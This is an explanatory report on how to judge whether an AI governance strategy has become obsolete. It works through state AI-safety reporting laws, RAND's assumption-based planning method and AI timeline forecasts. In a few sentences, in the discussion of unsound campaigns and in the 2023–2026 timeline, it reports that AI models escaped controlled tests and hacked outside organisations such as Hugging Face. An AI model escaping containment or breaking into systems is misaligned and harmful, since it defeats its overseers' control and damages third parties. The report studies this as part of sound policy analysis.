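# How to decide whether an AI governance strategy has become obsolete

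## What it means for a governance strategy to become obsolete

AI governance is the work of steering how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, international agreements, company policies and public pressure. The people who do it plan years ahead, so their plans contain guesses about how fast the technology will advance, who will hold office and which companies will lead. Alex Lintz (2025), in *The Game Board has been Flipped*, a post from January of that year, argued that too many of those guesses had gone wrong at once. Lintz listed seven recent developments and judged them "enough to render many existing AI governance strategies obsolete". In plain words they were these:

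- Forecasters expected very capable AI sooner than before. A plan that pays off in six years does little good if the systems it concerns arrive in three.
- Donald Trump had returned to the presidency. Lintz thought many people in the field had prepared for another Democratic administration, which left them with proposals, contacts and arguments for the wrong audience.
- OpenAI's o1 model had shown that an AI system answers better when it spends more computation on the question itself, on top of the computation that went into training it. The best answers may then go to whoever can pay for them, which hurts any plan that relies on outsiders seeing what the strongest systems can do.
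- DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had matched o1's approach at far lower cost and published most of its methods. Lintz now put China three to twelve months behind the United States, where received wisdom had been about two years. That leaves little room for a plan in which America uses its lead to slow down and work on safety.
- OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a data-centre project on which they intended to spend $500 billion over four years. If computing power is most of what it takes to build human-level AI, one company might pull clear of the rest, and a plan that works through a more cautious competitor loses its lever.
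- Companies seemed likely to keep their strongest models in-house for longer. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would miss the most dangerous ones.
- Catastrophic risk had dropped out of most news coverage of AI, so campaigns that counted on public alarm to move politicians had less of it to use.

Lintz then listed work that now looked less promising: cooperation with the EU and the UK, international agreements not designed with Trump in mind, ambitious national safety legislation, and appeals to the American left. Export controls on chips also looked somewhat weaker. Lintz saw more promise in communication aimed at the public and the right, jobs inside the leading companies, and new proposals that Republicans could support. Lintz called this early thinking and expected much of it to change.

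Readers disputed some of the premises. One replied that DeepSeek's free copies would scare investors away from AI companies and so delay progress. Another doubted that in-house use was growing, and estimated that GPT-4 was released about seven months after its initial training ended, while a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was released two to nine months after.

A definition of "obsolete" also needs to distinguish strategies that are finished from those that have become less promising but may recover. Lintz lists European cooperation among the things less likely to work, for example, but adds that a Democratic administration after the 2028 election might give European rules a good deal of attention.

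### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a group of campaigners wants a state law that obliges AI companies to report on safety. What they have is a governance strategy: a plan for changing how people develop or use AI through laws, agreements, company policies, institutions or public opinion. Behind it lies a theory of change, the chain of steps by which an activity should produce its intended result. For this campaign the chain runs roughly as follows:

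1. The campaigners draft a bill and find a legislator to sponsor it.
2. The legislature passes the bill and the governor signs it.
3. Companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents.
4. Officials read the reports and penalise companies that lie or stay silent.
5. Companies take more care because they expect scrutiny, and officials learn of dangers early enough to act.
6. Serious accidents become rarer.

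California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is a concrete example of the middle of this chain. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and protects whistleblowers, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). According to the National Law Review, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Every three months, large developers must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

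This way of writing out plans comes from the evaluation of social programmes. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, Weiss broke a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people into fifteen steps, from hearing about the course to staying in the job. Each step is an assumption that can fail. Trainees may drop out, for example, or learn a trade in which nobody is hiring. Weiss noted that even the best such schemes raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10 per cent, and concluded that "all policy is theory", meaning that a policy is a claim that if we do A, B will follow.

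Some of Weiss's steps, such as whether decent jobs exist nearby, lie outside the programme's control. For an AI strategy, facts like these make up the strategic environment. They include the pace of AI progress, who governs, and who leads the industry. Maas (2023), in *Advanced AI Governance*, used the similar term "strategic parameters" and argued that they determine which interventions are viable. The campaigners can rewrite their bill, but they cannot decide whether Congress overrides state law. When Newsom signed the California act, Lima-Strong (2025) wrote in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that it could become a template for other states if Washington did not preempt such rules. The absence of federal preemption is a load-bearing assumption, meaning one whose failure would force a significant change in the plan.

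Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress. Writers set very different thresholds for it. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a collection of published definitions, includes one that requires a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, one that requires a tenfold acceleration in world economic growth, and one that requires only effects on society that are significant and hard to reverse. Two people can therefore disagree about when transformative AI will arrive just because they have different events in mind.

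Timelines are a forecast of when transformative AI, or some other stated milestone, will arrive. A probability distribution is better than a single year because it shows how unsure the forecaster is. In an invented example, a campaigner gives a 15 per cent chance of arrival by the end of 2028 and a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2034. If the first safety reports would reach officials at the start of 2029, the campaigner accepts a 15 per cent chance of being too late.

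### Four conditions that look alike

Imagine that two years have passed and the campaign has made nobody safer. An outsider sees one fact, failure, which has several possible causes.

The World Bank's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* distinguishes implementation failure, where a programme never delivers its outputs, from theory failure, where it delivers them but they make no difference. The distinction dates back to at least 1971. A model from that year by the evaluator Suchman, reproduced in Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland's *Evaluation Research* (1976), places "program failure" between an activity and the process it should start, and "theory failure" between that process and the desired effect.

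Neither label indicates when a theory went wrong or whether it might become right again. That may be tolerable for a job-training scheme, since local labour markets usually change slowly. AI strategists need to make these distinctions because their environment can change substantially between one legislative session and the next. The field has no settled terms for them, so this report uses working definitions.

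| Condition | State of the load-bearing assumption | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Obsolete | False now, and unlikely to become true again in time to matter | Drop the strategy and move its people and drafts elsewhere |
| Dormant | False now, but may become true again in time to matter | Stop the costly work, keep the cheap parts alive, and decide what event would restart it |
| Unsound from the start | Already false when the work began | Redesign the strategy, since waiting will not help |
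| Sound but poorly carried out | Still true | Keep the strategy and repair the execution |

The reporting campaign would become obsolete if Congress passed a law, with no end date, that barred states from regulating how companies develop AI. The bill's supporters might still win their vote, but the statute would have no force, and they would do better to take their draft to Washington. The White House asked Congress for something close to this in March 2026, in a framework stating that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Congress has not passed such a law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) pointed out that in late November the main attempts to override state laws were still an executive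 order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws of roughly the type the campaign wants, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. So far, the White House's request has not made the strategy obsolete.

Utah's HB 286 is an example of a dormant strategy. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, sponsored the bill in early 2026. Titled *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), it would have required developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments. A House committee backed it unanimously, according to Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026). On 12 February, the White House memo *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) called the bill "unfixable". Axios'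 *Scoop* (2026) took the pressure as a sign that the administration was starting to intervene in the states directly. Within days the House majority leader moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026).

The bill's supporters had assumed that a Republican legislature could pass it without a fight with a Republican White House. That stopped being true in February, though nothing in that record suggests that they blundered. The assumption may become true again. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported in December that Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in the coming session. A sponsor's intention is weak evidence that the opposition has softened, but if supporters had dissolved their coalition in the spring, they would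 now have to rebuild it quickly.

Whether a strategy is dormant or obsolete can depend solely on how soon someone expects transformative AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described a draft bill that two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, circulated in June 2026. The bill would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and then lapse unless Congress renewed it. Fiefia objected to a three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Under such a freeze, a campaign for state laws would be dormant for someone who expects transformative AI in fifteen years and could wait, but obsolete for someone who expects it in two.

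An unsound campaign may win everything it asks for and still fail. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law, SB 53, did not cover the incident, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, thinks that was a mistake. If the campaign for SB 53 assumed that the law's reporting duties would catch the first serious incidents, that assumption was already false when Governor Newsom signed it.

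No model had done such a thing in 2025, so one could argue, with some force, that the law was reasonable for its time and the environment changed. But the risk was already in view eight months before the signing, when Lintz urged regulators to look beyond release because companies might use their most dangerous models internally first. Either way, the remedy is to rewrite the rule. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI itself has asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing.

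Poor execution is the easiest of the four to fix, if somebody recognises it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released a coding model. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing state law. If the allegation is correct and the state never acts, the chain breaks at the fourth step for lack of staff or will, and the campaigners should press for investigators and clearer guidance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

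This diagnosis is less certain than it looks, however. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, also complained that SB 53 only requires a company to choose its own safety plan, follow it and be honest about it. If he is right, even perfect enforcement might change very little, and the campaign should be classed as unsound after all. Chatterjee and colleagues argued in 1976 that when a programme fails to start its intended process, evaluators should question the theory behind it as well as the programme itself.

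### Main shifts, 2023 to December 2026

- May 2023: prominent scientists and executives sign a public statement that AI could cause human extinction.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI safety.
- September 2024: OpenAI releases o1, and Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a broader forerunner of SB 53.
- January 2025: Trump takes office, DeepSeek releases its rival to o1, and OpenAI announces Stargate.
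- 1 July 2025: the Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recalls.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.
- 20 March 2026: the White House asks Congress to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome.
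- May 2026: the administration considers vetting frontier models before release, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raise fears about cybersecurity.
- Summer 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their models escaped tests and broke into outside organisations.
- 23 July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would limit state rules for AI developers.
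- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate by the count of Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- 19 November 2026: Trahan proposes a revised FRONTIER Act under which stricter state laws would survive.

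## Finding the assumptions a strategy rests on

Whether the state-law campaign is obsolete, dormant, unsound or just badly run depends on which of the assumptions it rests on have failed. The campaigners cannot check assumptions they have never written down, and few organisations write theirs down. A well-developed method for finding them comes from military planning.

In 1987 RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, began helping the US Army to plan thirty years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends into a single most likely future, and RAND's researchers doubted that this worked over such a distance. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, started instead from something planners can find out today: what their own plan takes for granted. The method has five steps:

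1. List the important assumptions behind the plan.
2. Pick out those that events could plausibly overturn within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts, which are events that would show such an assumption weakening.
4. Take shaping actions, which help the assumption to hold.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Steps three to five are little use if the first two have missed the assumption that fails.

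### Load and vulnerability

Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as "an assertion about some characteristic of the future" that underlies an organisation's operations or plans. They deliberately did not make the definition depend on how well supported the assertion is, because planners often mistake their judgements for facts. They called load-bearing assumptions "important"; the term "load-bearing" comes from Dewar's 2002 book, *Assumption-Based Planning*.

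The newer word, "load-bearing", is less misleading because many things matter to an organisation without its plan depending on them. In 1990 the Army assumed that it would fight alongside allied forces, and it had spent heavily to prepare for that. But it would fight in the same way if it occasionally had to fight alone, so the assumption was not load-bearing. The Army also assumed that its long-range weapons would work. That assumption was load-bearing, because the Army would need a different plan if an enemy learned to defeat them.

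An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the planning time horizon, the furthest date the plan considers. Without a horizon, every assumption is vulnerable, because anything can fail eventually. The event need not be likely. During the Cold War, the Army assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That could have ended in several ways: an enemy might overrun Europe, the allies might ask the Americans to leave, or the Soviet threat might disappear. According to Dewar and colleagues, nobody would have picked the last as the most plausible, but it happened. They therefore advise planners not to trim the list of possible events too early.

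Their main test case was a September 1990 draft of the Army's future doctrine. They read the documents, interviewed the officers who wrote them, and agreed with those officers on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. They published nine as a sample and judged in retrospect that only the implicit ones among the nine were arguably load-bearing.

For step two, 16 experts at RAND, almost half of them serving officers, imagined waking after thirty years asleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. They had to guess what the Army now did and how it fought, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Their questions showed which changes they thought would matter, without requiring a forecast. One question was whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman, which cast doubt on the assumption that the Army would keep a leading role in global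 stability. Another was whether there had been breakthroughs in weapons and propulsion, which threatened the assumption about long-range weapons.

The researchers then matched questions to assumptions in group discussion and kept four pairs for the next stage. They admitted that they had no systematic procedure for this and that some bias was inevitable.

The state-law campaigners could use the puzzle by imagining that they fall asleep now, wake at the end of 2030, and must decide whether their reporting law was worth having. They might ask whether the law is still in force, or whether the public learned of the worst AI accident before any official did. Each question is about something the campaign is counting on.

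### Drawing out what nobody has written down

People fail to recognise some implicit assumptions, and they know about others but prefer not to raise them. The Army's planners had not discussed whether a separate Army would exist in fifteen years. An advocacy group may be just as slow to ask whether it is the right organisation for the job.

One way to find a strategy's assumptions is to look for choices that reject an alternative, then ask what the world must be like for the chosen option to be better. An army that says "We will stress offensive operations" has made such a choice. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals little, since hardly any army would aim for the worst. Similarly, "we want strong safety rules" doesn't help identify a campaign's assumptions, but a campaign that says "we will go to state legislatures before Congress" is assuming that states can act sooner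 and that Congress will not undo their work.

This is also why the method needs a plan made to fit a budget. When Dewar and colleagues tried it on a ranked list of Army equipment projects, written without regard to cost, they found only very general assumptions, because the list covered nearly every possible future. A policy group's list of everything it would like governments to do would probably have the same problem.

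A second technique comes from a later RAND test of Force XXI, the Army's concept for the early twenty-first century. In *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, Dewar, Isaacson and Leed rewrote the concept as pairs of the form "we assume this, therefore we do that." If an assumption has no action attached, the planning is unfinished. Actions without a stated assumption are more interesting, because somebody presumably had a reason for them and never wrote it down. The researchers sent the list to Army planners to rate, and the planners added many implicit assumptions of their own.

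Dewar recommends showing the list to a newcomer and saying that it contains every load-bearing assumption the planners could think of. The newcomer may add something that seemed too obvious to mention, and some of the most critical assumptions emerge this way. He also warns that a plan can create new assumptions. A company that builds a novel kind of factory to compete with a cheaper rival may now depend on interest rates staying stable for three years, which had nothing to do with the original problem. Similarly, campaigners who copy the design of SB 53 take on the assumption that companies will choose demanding safety plans for themselves.

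It can be hard to persuade planners that they are making an implicit assumption. Dewar and colleagues suggest using the documents to show where the plan relies on the assumption, how the plan would suffer without it, and that nobody has discussed what to do if it fails.

### Following the chain

People who evaluate social programmes do related work by a different route. The campaigners can treat each step of their theory of change as an assumption, as Weiss did with the job-training scheme, and ask what must hold for one step to produce the next:

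- For a signed law to produce company reports, the law must stay in force and apply to the right companies.
- For the reports to produce official action, they must describe the real dangers, and somebody competent must read them.
- For official action to produce fewer accidents, officials must have enough time and power to prevent them.

Drawing the chain this way exposes links that a search for choices would miss, because the planners never made a choice about them. For example, the campaigners simply expect officials to read the reports. But the chain usually has no dates, and a link that holds today may break in 2029, so the campaigners still need RAND's second step.

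One assumption can also hide another. Few supporters of a bill would think to question the assumption that "the law will matter". To find what it depends on, they can imagine that the bill passes exactly as written and makes no difference, and then ask why. One reason might be that AI developed faster than the law did. So "the law will matter" assumes that the law takes effect before the systems it covers arrive, and that in turn assumes a timetable. For example, the sponsor might introduce the bill in January 2027, the governor might sign it that autumn, the duties might begin in 2028, and the first reports might reach officials at the start of 2029. Supporters can then compare these dates with a forecast of AI development.

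Another reason might be that the harm came from something outside the law's scope, as in the Hugging Face break-in. "The law will matter" therefore also rests on the unstated assumption that the law covers the activity that causes the harm.

### Ten assumptions behind the state-law campaign

The table below applies both steps to a campaign that starts in December 2026, in a state with no such law, with a horizon at the end of 2030. Load is high if the campaigners would need a different strategy when the assumption failed, medium if they would have to redesign part of this one, and low if they could carry on. Vulnerability is high if failure is likely or something similar has already happened, medium if a plausible event could cause it, and low if such an event is hard to imagine.

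| Depends on | Assumption | Load | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1. The first reports arrive before transformative AI does | High | Medium |
| Time | 2. Dangers develop slowly enough for officials to act on a report | High | Medium |
| Technology | 3. The law covers the models and activities that cause harm | Medium | High |
| Technology | 4. Companies' tests can detect dangerous capabilities | High | Medium |
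| Political conditions | 5. Congress does not override the law | High | Medium |
| Political conditions | 6. The governor signs the bill | High | Medium |
| Political conditions | 7. Catastrophic AI risk stays in the news | Low | High |
| Political conditions | 8. The state keeps an attorney general who can sue | High | Low |
| Other actors' behaviour | 9. Companies report honestly | High | Medium |
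| Other actors' behaviour | 10. Officials read the reports and respond | Medium | High |

Campaigners worry about assumptions like 7, and it is certainly vulnerable. But months after Lintz noted the loss of coverage, California enacted SB 53, so a campaign can apparently win without headlines. California is only one state, and an unusual one, so a campaign elsewhere might judge that its strategy depends more heavily on this assumption.

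Assumption 8 is the reverse. Nobody could enforce the law without an official able to sue, but no state seems likely to abolish that job. The campaigners can record this assumption without monitoring it.

Congress is harder to rate. The Senate's vote against a moratorium, the Democrats' election victory and Trahan's revised bill make an override look less likely. But the White House has asked for one, and members of Congress keep drafting bills that contain some form of it. "Medium" seems right for now, though it might have been "high" in the summer.

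The governor may not sign the bill even in a friendly state, as Newsom's veto of SB 1047 showed. A veto would also make assumption 1 less likely to hold. If the risk in the invented forecast rises evenly from 15 per cent at the end of 2028 to 50 per cent at the end of 2034, delaying the first reports by a year raises the chance of being too late to about 21 per cent.

Sorting the assumptions by what they depend on helps the campaigners decide whom to consult. A legislative aide may know a lot about assumption 5 but nothing useful about assumption 4. Sorting also shows the campaigners what they can change themselves. They can redraft the bill to widen its coverage, but they can't influence when transformative AI arrives.

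A finished table of assumptions can be falsely reassuring. Davis (2012), reviewing two decades of RAND's work on uncertainty, criticised the practice of showing policymakers a list of assumptions, getting their agreement, and then presenting results as if the matter were settled. He argued that even when policymakers find every assumption reasonable, analysts should check whether anything they left out because it was uncertain would change the conclusion, and should suggest ways to prepare for being wrong.

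### Where the method breaks

Planners tend to miss the assumptions that everyone around them shares. Echevarria (1998), in *Tomorrow's Army*, called the search for assumptions "at best a solipsistic process", because people find only what they are willing to question. His example is the armies of Europe and the United States before 1914. Their theorists understood that modern rifles and artillery had created a deadly zone, a thousand metres or more across, in front of any defender. They argued openly that superior firepower might get attackers through it, but left unstated their assumption that an army had to cross the zone to win decisively. Britain, France, Germany and the United States all wrote much the same form of attack into their regulations, so an officer who consulted a foreign colleague would probably have heard the same assumption.

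Lintz describes a similar problem, complaining that many people in AI governance had prepared for another Democratic administration. Review by colleagues does little good if they expect the same election result. Davis describes the method as a job for "fierce critics" of the plan, and a Republican legislative aide might have been a better one than another AI researcher.

Outsiders also make mistakes. Echevarria points out that Ivan Bloch, a banker, correctly predicted that the next war would be an entrenched stalemate but wrongly concluded that states would therefore give up war. In 1902, H. G. Wells did not expect aeroplanes to fly until about 1950.

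The ratings are judgements too. In *The Joker Is Wild* (2011), Marshall, a retired brigadier general, complained that American military doctrine required valid assumptions but gave planners no way to tell whether an assumption was valid. He proposed colour-coded scales for how probable, critical and sensitive an assumption is, where "sensitive" means that a small change in conditions would produce a large shift. Scales like these make disagreements easier to see, but the person choosing each colour may have a stake in the rating. A group that has spent three years on state legislation has a reason to rate federal override as unlikely. Dewar and colleagues accept that office politics will affect which assumptions people call important. They ask planners to get their leaders' agreement before dropping any from the list, which does not help much if the leaders have the same stake.

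Several assumptions can also fail together. Dewar and colleagues tell planners to consider failures one at a time unless a particular combination clearly has special effects. Considering every combination would be impractical, since *M* vulnerable assumptions can fail in 2^*M* − 1 combinations, or 1,023 for the campaign's ten. In Scenario Plus' *Book Review* of the 2002 book, Ian Alexander objected that this approach is inadequate for complex safety-critical systems. He argued that their engineers dealt with the easy paths to failure long ago, so a serious accident now needs five or more causes.

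The assumptions behind a strategy can also fail together. Germany's war plan in 1914, one of Marshall's examples, assumed that Britain would stay out and that France would fall within six weeks. Britain entered the war and its troops helped France hold out, so the first failure made the second more likely. For the state-law campaign, a sudden jump in AI capabilities could make transformative AI arrive sooner, leave officials less time to act on a report, make the law's definitions out of date, and push Congress to take over the subject.

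Correlation between assumptions can make a plan more likely to work than you would calculate by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose a plan needs eight assumptions to hold, and each has a 90 per cent chance. If they fail independently, the chance that all eight hold is about 43 per cent (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43). If a single shock would break all eight, and nothing else would break any of them, the chance is 90 per cent.

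When several assumptions fail together, the fallback for one of them may no longer work. If the law turns out to have a gap, the campaigners can ask the legislature to amend it the following year, which is reasonable if the gap is the only problem. But if the jump in capabilities that caused the gap also means dangerous systems will arrive sooner, they may not have a year. Nobody can examine all 1,023 combinations, but it makes sense to examine a few that share a plausible cause.

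### Whether the method improves plans

There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues, who invented it, wrote that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that following a single plan for years cannot prove it either unless a competing plan runs in parallel. They proposed judging the method by whether planners find it useful, and they called it a success by that measure. But planners can find an exercise useful without making better decisions afterwards.

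By 2002 all four US military services had used the method, along with at least two foreign militaries, a large water district and a Fortune 100 company. Dewar conceded that it was hard to measure how many surprises the method had prevented, so he offered examples instead. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume an endless boom. The head of planning agreed to think about a downturn, but the market fell before the company had done so properly. Dewar judged that the company was not entirely prepared but "also was not entirely surprised" by the fall.

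A better example comes from 1987, when RAND noticed that an Army doctrine assumed, without saying so, that the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons. The Army changed the doctrine to address this explicitly, so the method led to a change in the plan. It is hard to know whether the new plan was better, because the American lead became more secure anyway.

The Force XXI study gives some reason for caution. The most serious vulnerability it identified was in peacekeeping and other operations short of war, and Dewar, Isaacson and Leed acknowledged that the Army already knew about it. Ranking a known problem first may still be useful, but it is a smaller achievement than finding a hidden one. Aaron, Trujillo and colleagues (2008) ran two sets of workshops on whether the method could help opposing groups debate counterterrorism strategy more systematically. The workshops did not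 test whether the strategies those groups chose worked any better.

Echevarria criticized the method but later proposed adapting it to examine new military concepts, and he thought the adaptation would take little effort. The small effort required is probably also the best argument for trying the method on an AI campaign. Dewar and colleagues expected hedging to take the most time and labour, and they allowed planners to stop after any step. The first two steps need a written plan, the people who wrote it and a few critics who do not share their politics, so these steps would be worth doing even if they revealed only one assumption the campaigners had missed.

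## Testing a strategy against the time available

The first assumption in the campaigners' table is that safety reports reach officials before transformative AI arrives. Almost every governance strategy depends on some version of this assumption, which is easier to test than most because planners can quantify it.

The test compares two quantities. The lead time, *L*, is the time from starting an intervention to its having an effect. The arrival time, *T*, is how long transformative AI takes to appear, which the planner gives as a probability distribution. P(*T* > *L*) is then the probability that the work pays off first. If late work is worthless, this is also the share of the work's value that remains once the planner allows for the risk of being late. If late work keeps some fraction of its value, *s*, the formula is slightly longer:

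Share of value kept = P(*T* > *L*) + *s* × P(*T* ≤ *L*)

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to his own career in March 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. After publishing *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, Ord had come to think there was no time to write another. A book needs about five years to make a difference, counting the planning, contract, writing and publication, and at least another year to have an influence. But Ord gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. The project therefore keeps about 80 per cent of its value even if a late book is worth nothing, and about 85 per cent if a late book is worth a quarter as much as one that arrives in time.

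A 20 per cent loss rarely settles a decision. The book is still the better choice if, before that loss, it would be worth more than 1.25 times as much as a project that has its effect immediately. Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that if the best option takes five to ten years, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for timelines.

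A strategy is less likely to have enough time if the forecast is shorter. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. Ord divided one of Kokotajlo's probability distributions by US presidential term. The last column below is 100% minus the total chance of arrival by each date.

| Term ends | Chance of arrival during the term | Value kept by work finished when it ends |
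|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 28% | 72% |
| January 2033 | 35% | 37% |
| January 2037 | 13% | 24% |
| Later terms | 24% | |

Finishing in January 2033 instead of January 2029 roughly halves a strategy's value, but a further four-year delay lowers it by only 13 percentage points. Delay reduces value most when it spans the years in which the forecaster thinks arrival is most likely. On this forecast, a strategy that finishes in January 2033 has to be about 2.7 times as valuable as an immediate one to be worth choosing.

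### Estimating the lead time

Planners can easily miscalculate *L*, which runs from today until the strategy has its effect. A group that has spent three years on a bill and expects results in one more has a lead time of one year. For the state-law campaign, *L* ends when officials can act on a report, which may be more than a year after the governor signs the bill.

The lead time is uncertain too. Under the campaigners' invented forecast, their chance of being too late is 15 per cent if the bill passes in the first session and the first reports arrive at the start of 2029. It is 21 per cent if the bill needs a second session and the reports arrive at the start of 2030. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the overall chance is about 18 per cent.

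The formula also treats the law's value as if it came all at once. Suppose instead that the law does equal good in each of the six years from 2029 to 2034, and stops doing good when transformative AI arrives. The chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived falls from 85 per cent to 50 per cent over that period, so the law keeps about 68 per cent of its value. The formula's figure of 85 per cent is closer to the truth if the law matters mainly in the last months before transformative AI arrives.

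### Which arrival?

The two forecasts concern different events. Ord forecasts AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned, that is, if it pursued goals its makers did not intend. Kokotajlo forecasts AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A company might have such a system for some time before science as a whole moved twice as fast. Ord describes his distribution as broader than Kokotajlo's, so they probably also disagree, but these figures don't show by how much.

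In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed several other things people mean by "timelines". They include the time until AI has a specified effect on the physical world, until humans effectively no longer play a part in AI research, and until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

A planner should pick the event that would end the strategy's usefulness. For the reporting law, it is probably the point at which AI research inside the companies moves too fast for officials to respond to what they read. A retraining scheme for displaced workers has a different deadline, closer to another of Ord's examples, the point at which half of all people are permanently unemployable. The same published forecast can't be right for both strategies.

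### Forecasts that keep moving

Since 2025, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved later and then earlier again. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) set out a detailed scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI. At the time, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought arrival as likely as not, were somewhat later.

Progress then seemed slower than in the scenario, and they moved their forecasts back. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to write code autonomously in the early 2030s and had set 2034 as the horizon for superintelligence.

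By April the forecasts were moving earlier instead of later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly again and estimated that AI was progressing 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the 2027 scenario.

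The largest change came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities and risks, spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

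Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly a system good enough that a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In the distribution that Ord used in March, Kokotajlo had given that a 28 per cent chance of happening by January 2029.

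It is unclear how far a planner should follow them. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that a later OpenAI report used a similar measure and found only a small increase in the company's own rate of progress. It adds that most people in the AI safety community still thought the most extreme risks were a few years away. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half.

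However, forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked predictions, including some of Todd's own, against the previous 18 months of progress. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94 per cent by September. The November report justifies moving some probability to earlier dates, but it is mostly about one company, and planners who see only the published version can't check the evidence that persuaded METR.

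The November forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Since August, the group has forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as technically feasible. That assumption may be wrong, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. The Indian Express reported, however, that President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

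Suppose a planner accepts a published forecast of a 50 per cent chance of arrival before 2028 if nobody slows down, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown that would push arrival past that date. The planner's estimate for arrival before 2028 is then 35 per cent (0.7 × 0.5). Using the published 50 per cent in the test would make slow strategies look worse than the planner thinks they are.

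### Why one named year misleads

Most people who hear a timeline forecast take away only a single year. The distribution that Ord reproduced from Kokotajlo peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80 per cent of the distribution ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Summarising this as "four years" would lead most listeners to think of three to five years.

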